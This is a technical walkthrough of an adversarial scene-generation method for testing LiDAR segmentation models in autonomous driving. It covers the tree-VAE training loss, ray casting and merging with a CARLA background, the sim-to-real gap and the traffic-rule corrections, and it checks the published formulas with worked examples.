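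Training adjusts all the networks together to make one sum as small as possible. For a tree with $K$ nodes, of which $N_m$ have type $m$, the sum is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{CE}(\hat c_i,c_i)\;+\;\sum_m\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{i:\,c_i=m}\lVert\hat g_i-g_i\rVert^2\;+\;\text{KL}.$$

The first term measures how well the classifier predicts the node types $c_i$. CE stands for cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true type. A car node adds 0.105 before averaging if the classifier gives it a 90% chance of being V, and 2.30 if the chance is only 10%. This term trains the T-VAE to predict how many vehicles there are and which branches they belong in.

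The middle term is the squared error of the properties, such as positions and headings, averaged within each node type and then summed over the types. In the example, an error in the road node has a weight of 1, and an error in one of the three V nodes has a weight of 1/3. Dividing by all 15 nodes instead would give the road a weight of 1/15, and rare types would have little influence on the training. The separate averages prevent this, but they make a misplaced car count for less in a scene with many cars than in one with few.

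KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each cloud of codes lies from the standard bell curve:

$$\text{KL}=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{32}\big(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\ln\sigma_k^2\big).$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1 adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information about the scene. A coordinate with mean 1 and spread 0.5 adds 0.82. The KL term therefore penalizes storing information, so the T-VAE should store a detail in the code only if doing so reduces the other two terms by more than it increases the KL term.

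This could be a problem for exact positions. Ding and colleagues list a normalisation factor of 40 for locations in the traffic version. If the training compares positions on that scale, in metres, an error of 2 m becomes 0.05, or 0.0025 when squared. Correcting it would reduce the loss by very little compared with a KL penalty of 0.82, even though 2 m is enough to put a car across a lane marking. In the worst case, the decoder ignores the code and returns much the same layout every time, a well-known VAE failure called posterior collapse.

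The published objective gives all three terms equal weight, but implementations often add weights that papers leave out. Total collapse seems unlikely, at least on the toy problem, where random latent codes produced diverse pictures with varying numbers of boxes. Someone training a new T-VAE can check for collapse by decoding a few dozen random latent codes and measuring how much the vehicle positions vary.

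### Training data and settings

For the toy problem, Ding and colleagues generated 10,000 random scenes. For the traffic version, they extracted vehicle positions and headings, roads, and lanes from Argoverse, a public dataset of driving recordings with detailed maps. The T-VAE is trained only on these layouts, without laser scans or a segmentation model, so one trained T-VAE can be used to attack all four victim models.

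| Setting | Toy problem | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the latent code | 64 | 32 |
| Numbers in a feature vector | 128 | 64 |
| Properties per node | 6 | 3 |
| Normalisation factor for locations | 10 | 40 |
| Scenes per training batch | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Maximum passes through the data (epochs) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The paper doesn't give the number of Argoverse layouts, so the 1,000 epochs are hard to judge. The T-VAE could memorise most of a few hundred layouts, but it would have to find common patterns in many thousands. A tester should set some layouts aside and compare the errors on them with those on the training set.

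The choice of recordings also affects which failures the search can find. A T-VAE trained on few traffic jams will rarely generate one, even if jams are where the victim model does worst. Ding and colleagues concluded that their generated data follow the original distribution, but reported no statistics for comparing the generated traffic with Argoverse, such as vehicle counts or gaps between cars.

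### How the tree compared with the alternatives

The toy problem compared how well each method could find a scene that matched a target picture, with the error measured as the difference between the two images. Most methods searched the latent code of a trained generator, while direct search adjusted the 60 numbers that describe the scene. SPIRAL and L2C are existing methods that add objects one at a time. A search with a good start began from a slightly altered version of the correct answer.

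| Form of the scene | Method | Error from a random start | Error from a good start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Direct search | 86.0 | 7.9 |
| Fixed vector | VAE | 110.4 | 13.4 |
| One object after another | SPIRAL | 95.2 | 23.6 |
| One object after another | L2C | 115.4 | 14.1 |
| Grammar | Grammar VAE | 123.7 | 19.7 |
| Tree | T-VAE | 135.1 | 14.1 |

From a random start, the T-VAE had the largest error of all the methods. The difference between its error and the grammar VAE's is within the reported spread of the results (±16.9 and ±9.5), but there is no sign that the tree by itself makes a search easier. From a good start, the T-VAE did about as well as the VAE and L2C. The two fixed-vector methods had some help because they received the correct number of plates and boxes beforehand.

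The T-VAE's error from a random start fell to 14.5 once the search also enforced explicit rules about the scene. This supports the main reason for choosing a tree, which was that it makes rules convenient to apply. It is weaker evidence that a tree works better than a grammar, because the grammar VAE ran without rules. Ding and colleagues acknowledged that the grammar VAE could use simple rules, but argued that it can only impose hard constraints on which objects occur together, whereas the tree can also handle colours and distances. They did not test a graph model.

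### When a small step adds or removes a car

During training, the decoder always receives the true node types. If the classifier wrongly predicts E where the training tree has a Q node, the error adds to the cross-entropy loss, but the program still expands the branch with the Q decoder. This technique, called teacher forcing, gives the generated tree the same shape as the original, so every generated node has a true counterpart for comparison. During generation there is no true tree, so the program uses the classifier's predictions.

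The decoders may then receive features unlike any from their training. A mistake near the top of the tree is also worse than one near the bottom, because calling the Q node empty removes both A and B, while calling car C empty removes only one car. If the classifier is right 98% of the time at each node, independently of the others, it gets all 15 nodes of the small road right 74% of the time, but all the nodes of a 60-node tree only 30% of the time. The model can therefore generate poor layouts despite a low training loss. To measure this, a tester can encode held-out layouts, decode them without the true types and count how many vehicles are recovered. Letting the decoder follow the classifier's choices during part of the training might reduce the problem.

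Another difficulty, even with a perfect classifier, is that the layout can change abruptly when the code changes slightly. The features and probabilities change smoothly with the code, but during generation the program always picks the most probable type. Suppose a code gives one node a 51% chance of being V and a 49% chance of being E, so a car appears. A tiny change to the code can reverse the two probabilities and remove the car.

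Deleting a car can change the IoU abruptly. The model in the earlier example labels 95% of the points correctly on a car at 10 m and 50% on a car at 40 m. With one car at each distance, deleting the near one lowers the IoU from 0.92 to 0.50, the same drop as moving it to 40 m. In practice, deleting the near car could also reveal others behind it, which might raise or lower the IoU.

If a scene contains no vehicle points and the model wrongly labels ten points as vehicle, the IoU is 0 / 10 = 0, the lowest possible score. With no false positives, it is 0 / 0, which is undefined. A search that only minimised the IoU could therefore favour empty roads, so a tester should require a minimum number of visible vehicle points. The rule in Scene Attack that vehicles should gather together also discourages empty scenes.

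Ding and colleagues did not report such jumps, but the jumps follow from the way the T-VAE picks node types. The search uses results from the codes it has tried to predict which new code will do more damage, and a sudden jump makes nearby results poor predictors. Gradients don't help much either. They can be used to move an existing car, but the choice of the most likely type stays constant until it flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

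Sampling the type from the probabilities would smooth the average score, but the same code would then produce different layouts on different runs, adding noise to each score. A simpler option is to freeze the node types for part of the search, so that changing the code moves and turns the vehicles without adding or removing any. Either way, the tester should save the list of node types with every IoU, so that when the score drops between two neighbouring codes, they can check whether the number of vehicles changed.

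## Turning a layout into a LiDAR scan

The T-VAE returns positions and headings, but a segmentation model takes points as input, so Ding and colleagues wrote a LiDAR simulator with PyTorch, a neural-network library. The simulator puts a three-dimensional car model at each position, finds where each laser ray first hits a car, and merges these points with a ready-made scan of the surroundings. The geometry is simple enough to check by hand, but it is harder to tell whether a model that fails on such a scan would also fail on a real one, because a real sensor loses some rays, measures distance with noise, and records how brightly each surface reflects.

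### Casting rays at the vehicles

Each car model is a mesh, a surface made of flat triangles. Suppose a corner of the mesh has coordinates $(a,b,c)$, measured from the point on the road under the car's centre. For a car at position $(p_x,p_y)$ with heading $\psi$, and a sensor at height $h$, that corner ends up at

$$x=p_x+a\cos\psi-b\sin\psi,\quad y=p_y+a\sin\psi+b\cos\psi,\quad z=c-h.$$

The layout doesn't store a height for each vehicle, so the conversion assumes a flat road. If the road in the background climbs by 2%, a car 40 m away ends up 80 cm too low.

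The simulator casts one ray for each of the 64 × 2,048 cells of the range map. With even spacing, the ray for row $i$ and column $j$ (both counted from zero) has the angles and direction

$$\theta_i=2°-\tfrac{27°}{63}\,i,\qquad \phi_j=\tfrac{360°}{2048}\,j,\qquad D=(\cos\theta_i\cos\phi_j,\ \cos\theta_i\sin\phi_j,\ \sin\theta_i).$$

A point on the ray is $O+tD$, where $O$ is the sensor and $t$ is the distance. To find out whether the ray hits a triangle with corners $V_0$, $V_1$ and $V_2$, the simulator uses the Möller–Trumbore algorithm, a standard method from computer graphics. Any point in the plane of the triangle is a weighted mix of the three corners, so where the ray meets the plane,

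$$O+tD=(1-u-v)V_0+uV_1+vV_2.$$

This gives three equations, one for each coordinate, with three unknowns. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the edges of the triangle that run from $V_0$ to $V_1$ and from $V_0$ to $V_2$, and let $T$ be the vector from $V_0$ to the sensor. With $d=(D\times E_2)\cdot E_1$, the solution is

$$t=\frac{(T\times E_1)\cdot E_2}{d},\qquad u=\frac{(D\times E_2)\cdot T}{d},\qquad v=\frac{(T\times E_1)\cdot D}{d}.$$

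The meeting point lies inside the triangle if $u$, $v$ and $1-u-v$ are all between 0 and 1. Both cross products appear twice, so the program computes each once and reuses it.

Take a sensor at (0, 0, 0), a ray pointing straight ahead along (1, 0, 0), and a triangle with corners (10, −1, −1), (10, 1, −1) and (10, 0, 1). Then $E_1=(0,2,0)$, $E_2=(0,1,2)$ and $T=(-10,1,1)$. The cross products are $D\times E_2=(0,-2,1)$ and $T\times E_1=(-2,0,-20)$, and $d=-4$. This gives

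$$t=\frac{-40}{-4}=10,\qquad u=\frac{-1}{-4}=0.25,\qquad v=\frac{-2}{-4}=0.5.$$

The three weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the ray hits the triangle at (10, 0, 0), 10 m from the sensor.

A ray that hits the rear of a car would also hit its front, so the program keeps only the smallest distance for each ray. These distances form the foreground range map $F$.

Testing every ray against every triangle in twenty cars with 1,000 triangles each would require 2.6 billion tests, and storing one distance per test would take about 10 gigabytes of memory. Most of those tests are unnecessary, because a car 10 m away covers only about 59 of the 2,048 columns. A program can handle one vehicle at a time and skip the columns outside that vehicle's outline.

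### Merging the vehicles with the background

The surroundings come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. Ding and colleagues collected two backgrounds there, called Highway and Intersection. (One of their figure captions mentions existing datasets instead, but the main text names CARLA.) They converted each background to a range map $B$ of the same size as $F$ and kept the nearer distance in every cell:

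$$M_{ij}=\min(F_{ij},B_{ij}).$$

If the background has a wall 25 m away in the cell of the example ray, the triangle at 10 m replaces it. If the wall were 6 m away, the cell would keep the 6 m and the car would be hidden there. Both maps record distances from the same origin along the same rays, so taking the minimum gives the same result as casting every ray through the complete scene. It also takes much less computation, because the program converts the background once and recomputes only the vehicles during the search.

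The comparison also produces the correct labels. A cell where $F_{ij}$ is smaller than $B_{ij}$ contains a vehicle point, and every other cell keeps its background label. Keeping those labels may be necessary for the Intersection background, because Ding and colleagues describe intersection scenes as having many more vehicles than highway scenes, and some of those vehicles could be part of the background. If a program labels them non-vehicle, a model's correct detections of them count as false positives.

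Storing a vehicle ID with each point's label lets the tester count how many points each car has left after occlusion and see which cars the model missed. A car with no visible points is still in the layout but doesn't affect the IoU.

In the last step, the program converts each filled cell back to a point:

$$x=t\cos\theta\cos\phi,\qquad y=t\cos\theta\sin\phi,\qquad z=t\sin\theta.$$

If this uses the angles of each cell's centre, background points at 40 m can shift by up to about 6 cm sideways and 15 cm vertically, unless the CARLA scan already used the same angles.

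Ding and colleagues call their simulator differentiable, meaning it can compute how the distances change when a car moves slightly. In the example, moving the triangle 1 cm closer shortens $t$ by 1 cm. Moving it sideways has no effect until the shift exceeds 50 cm, when the ray misses the triangle and the cell jumps from 10 m to 25 m. The gradient doesn't capture this jump, so it leaves out much of how the distances change at a car's outline. This didn't affect the published attacks, which were black-box.

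### Mistakes that are easy to make in the code

Empty cells have to count as infinitely far away. Many programs store a missing measurement as zero, which is smaller than any real distance. With zeros in the empty cells, taking the minimum would delete nearly all of the background, since the vehicles cover only a small part of the foreground map. After the merge, cells that are still infinite (usually sky) produce no point.

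A hit also needs $t$ above 0. The paper's conditions restrict only $u$, $v$ and $1-u-v$, which don't distinguish a triangle in front of the sensor from one behind it. For the example triangle, a ray pointing backwards along (−1, 0, 0) gives the same $u=0.25$ and $v=0.5$, but with $t=-10$. Taking the minimum would select −10 over any real distance. Multiplying −10 by the ray's direction to get a point would then put an extra point on the car in front and leave a hole in the background behind the sensor.

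This error is easy to overlook with ordinary cars. If the sensor is 1.7 m above the road, a car lower than the sensor can only affect the five rows of backward rays that point above the horizontal. A lorry 3.5 m high and 10 m away would affect about 29 rows.

The paper's formula for the horizontal angle, $\phi=\arctan(x/y)$, doesn't match the conversion back to points. A point at (10, 2, −1.2) gets an angle of 78.7 degrees and comes back as (2, 10, −1.2), with x and y swapped. The point at (−10, −2, −1.2), behind the sensor, gets the same angle and falls into the same cell. A road running straight ahead would end up running sideways, with the half behind the sensor on top of the half in front. The correct formula is $\phi=\operatorname{atan2}(y,x)$, which gives 11.3 degrees for the first point and −168.7 degrees for the second. The code probably doesn't contain this mistake, because cars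 standing across a sideways road would have been easy to notice.

Two smaller problems can also cause errors. If a ray runs parallel to a triangle, $d$ is zero, and the program must treat the ray as a miss instead of dividing by $d$. If several background points fall into one cell, the program should keep the nearest one, not the last one it read.

A simple check catches most of these mistakes. The tester converts a background to a range map, merges it with an empty foreground, and converts the result back to points. Every remaining point should be within half a cell of its original position. The tester can then add one car in front of the sensor, confirm that nothing behind the sensor has changed, and repeat the test with the car behind the sensor and on each side.

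### What the simulation leaves out

The simulator returns a point whenever a ray hits a triangle, but a real laser pulse can come back too weak to detect. *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that real scans have about 10% fewer points than ray casting predicts, and that some vehicles have far fewer. The loss depends on the material, the distance and the angle at which the ray meets the surface. Most rays go through window glass without producing a detectable return, so a real car often has holes in its scan where the windows are. A simulated car made entirely of solid triangles has no such holes.

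Ray casting also gives exact distances. The version of CARLA's LiDAR that labels every point has no built-in noise, so *Mind the domain gap* (Duc, Lai and colleagues, 2025) added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm. This is larger than Point Attack's 1 cm limit (if its coordinates are in metres), although random errors lack the harmful pattern that the attack searches for. CARLA's standard LiDAR does simulate weaker signals and missing points. If the two backgrounds came from that sensor, the generated cars would be the only objects in the scan without missing points, and this alone might make a model label them differently.

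The simulated scan also omits motion. A real sensor takes about a tenth of a second per turn, and the traffic moves during that time. The effect within a single car is small. A car 10 m away covers 59 columns, which the sensor passes in about 3 milliseconds. Even if that car and the one carrying the sensor approach each other at 60 metres per second, the distance between them changes by only 17 cm in that time.

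Reflected intensity is a bigger problem. A laser scanner records the strength of each echo, and a licence plate reflects much more light back than black paint. Segmentation models often use this value as well as distance, including several of the four victim models. But Ding and colleagues' range maps contain only distances, which they convert to just three coordinates for each point. They don't state what intensity the simulated points had. The code must have given those models some value, and the simplest choice would have been a constant such as zero.

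A constant intensity value could cause failures unrelated to traffic. A model that has learned to associate a bright patch at bumper height with a car would lose that clue for every simulated car. It might still recognise a fully visible car from its shape but miss one that is mostly hidden. The search would then find crowded layouts harmful partly because the intensity clue was missing, and the scenes would look like evidence of a problem with occlusion. Anyone repeating the attack should record the value used and try at least two others.

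### How large the gap is

Researchers usually measure this gap by training a model on simulated scans and testing it on real ones. Manivasagam and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 5,000 scans from one source at a time and tested it on the real validation scans of SemanticKITTI. The vehicle IoU was 0.36 after training on CARLA scans, 0.79 after LiDARsim scans, and 0.81 after real ones.

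LiDARsim also uses ray casting, but it builds its scenes from recordings. Its developers drove through several cities, removed the moving objects from the scans, and combined about three passes of each street into one detailed surface. They rebuilt more than 25,000 vehicles and other moving objects from real scans in a similar way. After ray casting, a neural network estimates each ray's probability of returning, and the program randomly drops rays according to these probabilities.

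The team also measured how much some of these parts matter, this time with a vehicle detector. All scores below are average precision on real scans, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training scans | Score |
|---|---|
| Real | 75.2 |
| LiDARsim, with learned ray loss | 71.6 |
| LiDARsim, with 10% of points dropped at random | 69.4 |
| LiDARsim, without ray loss | 69.2 |
| LiDARsim, with 140 designed car models instead of scanned ones | 65.9 |

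Replacing the scanned vehicles with designed models lowered the score by 5.7 points, more than twice the drop from leaving out ray loss. There were far fewer designed models, so part of the drop may come from lower variety. In a separate comparison on KITTI, the detector scored 11.5 after training on CARLA's default scans, which used the simplified shapes the simulator needs to detect collisions. Using the full car models raised the score to 42.2. Ding and colleagues gave few details about their meshes, so the quality and variety of the meshes are at least as important to check as the missing noise.

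Ray loss had a much larger effect in *DRUM*, by Miyawaki, Nakashima and colleagues (2026). They trained SqueezeSegV2, the predecessor of SqueezeSegV3, on scans from a video game and tested it on real KITTI scans. Without simulated ray loss, the car IoU was 1.1%. Dropping rays at random at the average real rate raised it to 55.2%, and DRUM, which learns where real sensors lose rays, raised it to 66.5%. An older learned method, from *Generative Range Imaging for Learning Scene Priors of 3D LiDAR Data* (2022), scored slightly higher on cars, at 67.3%.

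Random loss greatly affected SqueezeSegV2 but had almost no effect on the detector in the LiDARsim study. The input format may explain the difference. A range-map network receives a number for every cell, including the empty ones, so one trained on complete maps has never learned to handle holes, whereas a network that works on points just receives fewer of them. A second experiment by Miyawaki and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They trained three kinds of network on SynLiDAR, a simulated dataset, and measured the car IoU on SemanticKITTI.

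| Network | Form of the scan | Distances only (%) | With ray loss (%) | With ray loss and intensity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RangeNet | Range map | 6.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| RandLA-Net | Raw points | 29.6 | 40.5 | 57.4 |
| MinkowskiNet | 3D cells | 55.5 | 73.1 | 76.3 |

The range-map network gained by far the most from ray loss. Adding intensity hardly changed its score but gave the point-based network another 16.9 points. SqueezeSegV3, which uses range maps, is therefore the model in Scene Attack most likely to be reacting to missing ray loss, but the gap between simulated and real scans can also affect the other types of model.

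These experiments trained models on simulated scans and tested them on real ones. Scene Attack did the reverse, which may be easier. A network trained only on complete cars may fail on a car with holes, but real scans include both cars with holes and nearly complete ones. The low scores in the tables may therefore overstate the problem for Scene Attack.

Manivasagam and colleagues also tested the case relevant here, a detector trained only on real scans. They ran it on real test scans and on LiDARsim copies with the vehicles in the same places. When a predicted box had to reach an IoU of 0.5 with the true one, the detector scored 91.5 on the real scans and 90.2 on the copies, and it found or missed the same vehicles in both versions 94.7% of the time. At a stricter threshold of 0.7, agreement fell to 86.5%, and the score was higher on the copies (77.9 against 75.2). Similar averages can therefore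 hide different failures on individual vehicles. The result applies to LiDARsim, which uses scanned objects and a learned model of which rays are lost, and not to plain meshes in a CARLA background.

Ding and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence about their simulator. On simulated scans altered only by small point shifts aimed at other models, the vehicle IoU was 0.90 to 0.92 for SqueezeSegV3, 0.93 to 0.94 for PolarSeg and 0.95 to 0.96 for Cylinder3D. These are close to the three models' benchmark scores for cars on real scans. The classes and scenes differ, but the scores would have been much lower if the simulation itself caused many errors. This is good evidence that the models can handle simulated cars in ordinary positions, but it doesn't show whether they do equally well when only a corner of the car is visible.

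Comparisons between different scenes can't settle that, because the simulator and the traffic change together. Duc and colleagues made the same objection to earlier studies, which usually simulated an invented place and tested on a real one. They compared a real scan of streets in Ingolstadt, Germany, with a simulated scan of the same streets, using a 3D model built from the real scan. Matching surfaces were typically about 4 cm apart. But when they divided the space into 50 cm cells, the overlap between the labelled classes was only 29%, and it fell to 3.1% when they shifted one scan by 10 cm. That drop is strangely large for 50 cm cells, so the overlap figure is hard to interpret. The geometric comparison also left out vehicles, because the 3D model had none. The useful part for Scene Attack is the idea of comparing real and simulated scans of the same scene.

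### Replacing a real car with its rendered copy

A tester can make a matched pair for vehicles by replacing one car in a real scan with a rendered car of the same size in the same position. The road, the other traffic and the visible parts of the car stay almost the same. If the model does worse on the edited scan, the simulator is the cause. If it does equally well on both scans but fails on a generated layout, the rendering of the cars is probably not the cause.

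The tester needs a box around the car, either labelled or fitted to its points, to get its position, heading and size. The tester must remove the real car's points before the merge, because otherwise taking the minimum would mix points from the two cars. What was behind the removed car is unknown, so those cells start out empty, and a few may stay empty if the new car's outline is slightly smaller.

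Four versions of the same scan can separate the possible causes:

| Version | Distances on the car | Cells with a return on the car | Intensity throughout the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Real | Same as the real car | Real |
| B | Real | Same as the real car | Constant |
| C | Rendered | Same as the real car, where the mesh covers them | Constant |
| D | Rendered | Every visible cell of the mesh | Constant |

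A drop from A to B comes from the missing intensity, so the two versions are identical for models that don't use intensity. The car's shape and the noise in its distances change from B to C, and the lost returns change from C to D. Version D treats the car the way Scene Attack probably does.

Because the whole-scan IoU counts points, one distant car barely changes it. The tester should either replace every car in the scan or also record the share of correctly labelled points on each replaced car. The per-car share also isn't affected by the extra weight that rendered cars get in the whole-scan IoU because they tend to have more points than real ones.

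Suppose a model scores 0.93 on the real scans, 0.90 on the rendered copies and 0.60 on a generated layout. The simulated cars then account for about 0.03 of the 0.33 drop, provided that the simulator lowers the score by the same amount in both kinds of scene. It may not do so for hidden cars, as the intensity example showed. The tester should therefore group the replaced cars by distance and by how much of each car is visible, then compare each generated car with the matching group. If mostly hidden cars lose 0.20 when rendered and fully visible ones lose 0.01, an average of 0.03 would be far too low for a crowded junction, where many cars are mostly hidden.

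As a second check, the tester can do the reverse replacement, taking a harmful generated layout and replacing its rendered cars with points cut from real scans of cars at about the same distance and viewing angle. If the model still fails, the arrangement is much more likely to be the cause. This is harder to do well because a real car that was partly hidden from the sensor has no points on the hidden part. Where no suitable car is available, a tool such as DRUM can simulate lost returns and intensity in the generated scan. It keeps the simulated distances, so the labels remain valid. DRUM takes about 8 seconds per scan on a fast graphics card, or 13 minutes for a search with 100 scans, but processing only the worst layouts after the search would usually be enough.

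Neither replacement tests the CARLA background. To test it, the tester can run the model on the background with no generated cars and count the points it wrongly labels as vehicle. Suppose there are 500. With 2,000 generated vehicle points, all labelled correctly, the IoU is 2,000 / 2,500 = 0.80. If the search moves the cars further away until they have only 500 points, the IoU falls to 500 / 1,000 = 0.50, even though the model labels all of those points correctly. A search can therefore appear to succeed just by reducing the number of points on the cars, so the tester should report the background's false positives next to the IoU of every generated scene.

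## Searching for harmful layouts that obey traffic rules

A trained T-VAE and a LiDAR simulator can together turn any 32 numbers into a scan for a segmentation model to label. Scene Attack searches for numbers that make the model label the scan badly while the cars still obey traffic rules. It runs for at most 100 rounds and uses no gradients from the model. After each attempt, SAG, the framework behind Scene Attack, adjusts the layout to reduce rule violations. Some can remain, so a tester has to check the final layouts separately.

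### The problem and the loop

In terms of the latent code $z$, the problem that Ding and colleagues set is

$$\min_{z}\; L_t\big(x(z)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_K\big(x(z)\big)\le 0.$$

Here $x(z)$ is the layout that the T-VAE decodes from $z$. $L_t$ measures how well the victim model performs on the resulting scan, and $L_K$ measures how far the layout departs from the rules. $L_K$ is a sum of nonnegative errors, so the condition requires every error to be zero.

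For segmentation, Ding and colleagues lowered $L_t$ by raising the victim model's own loss $L_P$, but they reported the IoU. The loss can rise while the IoU stays the same. Suppose the model gives a point on a car a 40% chance of being vehicle, and so labels it non-vehicle. With a cross-entropy loss, that point adds 0.92. A new layout that lowers the chance to 10% raises this to 2.30, but the IoU doesn't change because the label was already wrong. An attacker who sees only the model's labels can't compute such a loss. A tester who cares about the IoU can minimise it directly, while requiring a minimum number of visible vehicle points so that the search doesn't just remove the vehicles.

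The published procedure runs roughly as follows:

```
draw a starting code z from the standard bell curve
repeat up to 100 times:
    choose a new code z, using the scores so far
    decode z into a tree of roads, lanes and vehicles
    cast the laser rays and merge the result with the background
    run the victim model and record its score
    make a corrected copy of the tree that obeys the rules
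    move z towards a code that decodes to the corrected copy
decode the last z and return the layout
```

In this order, the score is computed from the layout before the correction, but each round outputs the code of the layout after it. This does little harm if the search follows gradients, because the next step starts from the corrected code. But a black-box search learns from pairs of codes and scores, so it learns from false data if the program stores the corrected code with the score of the uncorrected layout. Ding and colleagues don't specify which pairs their program stored.

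It is safer to correct the code first, then decode it again, make the scan, query the model, and store the corrected code with its own score. This takes no extra queries. The tester should also keep the most harmful layout that passes a rule check, since the last layout may break a rule or be less harmful than an earlier one.

### The three traffic rules

SAG allows two kinds of rule. A node rule has the form $f(A)$, where $f$ is a test that node $A$ of the tree must pass. An edge rule links a node to its children $B_j$:

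$$f_1(A)\rightarrow \forall j\; f_2(B_j).$$

Under an edge rule, if a node $A$ passes the test $f_1$, all of its children must pass $f_2$. In Ding and colleagues' example, a blue node must have red children, so the program goes through the tree from the top and recolours the children of every blue node red. An edge rule can also change a child's type, for example from empty (E) to dividing (Q).

The traffic version has three rules.

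| Rule | What the program checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Roads match the given layout | Location, width and length of the road (R) node | Squared difference from the given road |
| Vehicles follow the lane direction | Direction of each lane (L) node | Squared difference from the preset direction |
| Vehicles gather but keep a distance | Types of the children of each dividing (Q) node | Cross-entropy, if fewer than two children are Q nodes |

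The road rule is needed because the background is fixed. Without it, the T-VAE might place its road 5 m to the left of the road in the CARLA scan, which would put the cars on the pavement or inside a building.

The main text of the paper describes the direction rule as a rule about vehicles, but the appendix applies it to the lane nodes. Correcting a lane's direction turns the cars in it only if the program stores their headings relative to the lane. If it stores compass headings, a car can still be sideways in a lane whose direction is correct.

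An edge rule from lanes to vehicles would only partly fix this, because it applies only to a lane's direct children. On the three-car road from earlier, car C is a child of its lane, but cars A and B are one level lower, under a Q node. A second edge rule could pass the lane's direction from each Q node to its children, but it is simpler to decode the scene and then compare each car's heading with the direction of the lane at its position.

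### How the crowding rule adds vehicles

Under the third rule, a Q node must have at least two Q nodes among its children until its block is smaller than 1.5 by 3. Suppose a Q node has no Q children, and the two children that the program selects have a 30% and a 10% chance of being Q. The penalty is then $-\ln 0.3-\ln 0.1=3.5$. Reducing the penalty makes both children more likely to be Q. Each new Q node adds vehicles, so the rule produces scenes with more vehicles, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

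The number of vehicles can grow quickly. In the three-car example, cars A and B share a block 20 m long and 1.75 m wide. Its Q node breaks the rule because its children are two vehicles and two empty quarters. If blocks are cut in the middle and thresholds are in metres, the rule requires two more Q nodes 10 m long, four 5 m long and eight 2.5 m long, where the rule stops, for a total of 15. If each Q node places a vehicle, as in the paper's appendix, 15 cars would have to fit into 20 m of lane, which has room for about four.

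The program must therefore have worked differently from this example. It may have satisfied the rule only partly, or the thresholds may use another scale, since the paper gives no unit. Anyone rebuilding the method should choose thresholds that suit the size of a car. With a length threshold of 12 m, the same block needs only three Q nodes. Three cars 4.5 m long take up 13.5 m of the 20 m, which is dense but possible traffic.

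The thresholds don't enforce the "keep a distance" part of the rule either. Below them, the program no longer requires more divisions, but the decoder can still make them. Two cars in neighbouring blocks can also overlap almost completely if they stand on either side of the shared border, at 9.9 m and 10.1 m along the lane. Each lane is also cut lengthwise, so its two halves can receive cars side by side, although a 3.5 m wide lane is too narrow for two 1.8 m wide cars.

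A tester therefore needs a separate overlap check. For two cars of length $\ell$ and width $w$ that both point along the lane, with a lengthwise distance $\Delta_x$ and a sideways distance $\Delta_y$ between their centres, the cars overlap if

$$|\Delta_x|<\ell\quad\text{and}\quad|\Delta_y|<w.$$

Twenty cars form only 190 pairs, so the check takes almost no time. It doesn't fit the edge-rule format when the cars are in different branches, but a program can compute it from the decoded positions. The published violation rates count only the road and direction rules, so they don't include this check.

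Even good rules can exclude dangerous scenes that occur on real roads. The direction rule excludes a car that has spun round to face against the traffic and a recovery truck standing across two lanes, although a segmentation model should recognise both. Ding and colleagues assumed that their rules were helpful or at least harmless, and wrote that the rules' correctness needs careful examination. The more recent *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* argues more broadly that rule-based strategies limit how many unforeseen failures a test can expose.

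### Pulling the code towards the correction

Correcting the tree is easy, because the program overwrites a heading or changes a node type. But the search works on codes, and usually no code decodes to exactly the corrected tree. SAG therefore looks for a nearby code whose tree is closer to the corrected one. Ding and colleagues used a proximal step for this, a standard tool for problems that combine two objectives:

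$$z'=\arg\min_{z'}\Big(L_K\big(\hat x(z'),\hat x'\big)+\tfrac12\lVert z'-z\rVert^2\Big).$$

$\hat x(z')$ is the tree that the new code produces, and $\hat x'$ is the corrected copy of the old tree. $L_K$ adds the squared errors of the corrected properties and the cross-entropies of the corrected node types. The second term penalises a large move, so that the new layout stays similar to the one the search chose. The decoder is differentiable, so a program can solve the step by gradient descent without querying the victim model. (The paper leaves out the dependence of $\hat x$ on $z'$. Read literally, its formula would leave the code where it was.)

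A single heading is enough to show how this works. Suppose the code has one number, which equals the car's heading error in degrees, and the car is 20 degrees off its lane. The step then minimises

$$z'^2+\tfrac12(z'-20)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2z'+z'-20=0$, so $z'=20/3\approx 6.7$ degrees. Two more steps reduce this to 2.2 and then 0.7 degrees. Each step divides the error by three, so the error never reaches zero.

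How fast the error shrinks depends on the units. If one unit of the code changes the error by $s$ units, each step divides the error by $1+2s^2$. Suppose the program measures headings in radians and one unit of the code turns the car by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. Then $1+2s^2=1.02$, and one step reduces an error of 20 degrees only to 19.6. Position errors could also shrink slowly if the rules use scaled values, because the traffic version divides locations by 40 before training. A tester can multiply $L_K$ by a larger weight or repeat the step until the violations are small enough. Either takes little work compared with making and labelling a scan.

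The attack can also undo the correction. If each search step adds 10 degrees to the heading error and each proximal step then divides the total by three, the error settles at 15 degrees before each correction and 5 degrees after it. A black-box search can leave larger errors, because its next proposal may be far from the last corrected code. The new layout then loses the progress of earlier rounds and gets only one correction.

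Node types behave differently from headings. The decoder picks the most probable type, so it may choose Q over four alternatives at a probability of only 40%. The rule is then satisfied even though the cross-entropy is 0.92. When a type changes from E to Q, the decoder generates a new branch, and the vehicles or lower Q nodes in it may break rules that the program did not check during the first correction. The program should therefore decode and check the tree again after every change of type.

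One number in the code usually affects several properties, so turning one car back into its lane may also shift or turn other cars. The squared distance in the proximal step limits the size of these side effects but doesn't prevent them.

The simplest way to fix the final layouts would be to correct each decoded tree directly, generate the scan from the corrected tree, and query the model again. The headings would then be exactly right, even if no code decodes to that layout. This last query is necessary because the IoU may rise if the violation caused part of the harm.

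### Choosing the next code with Bayesian optimisation

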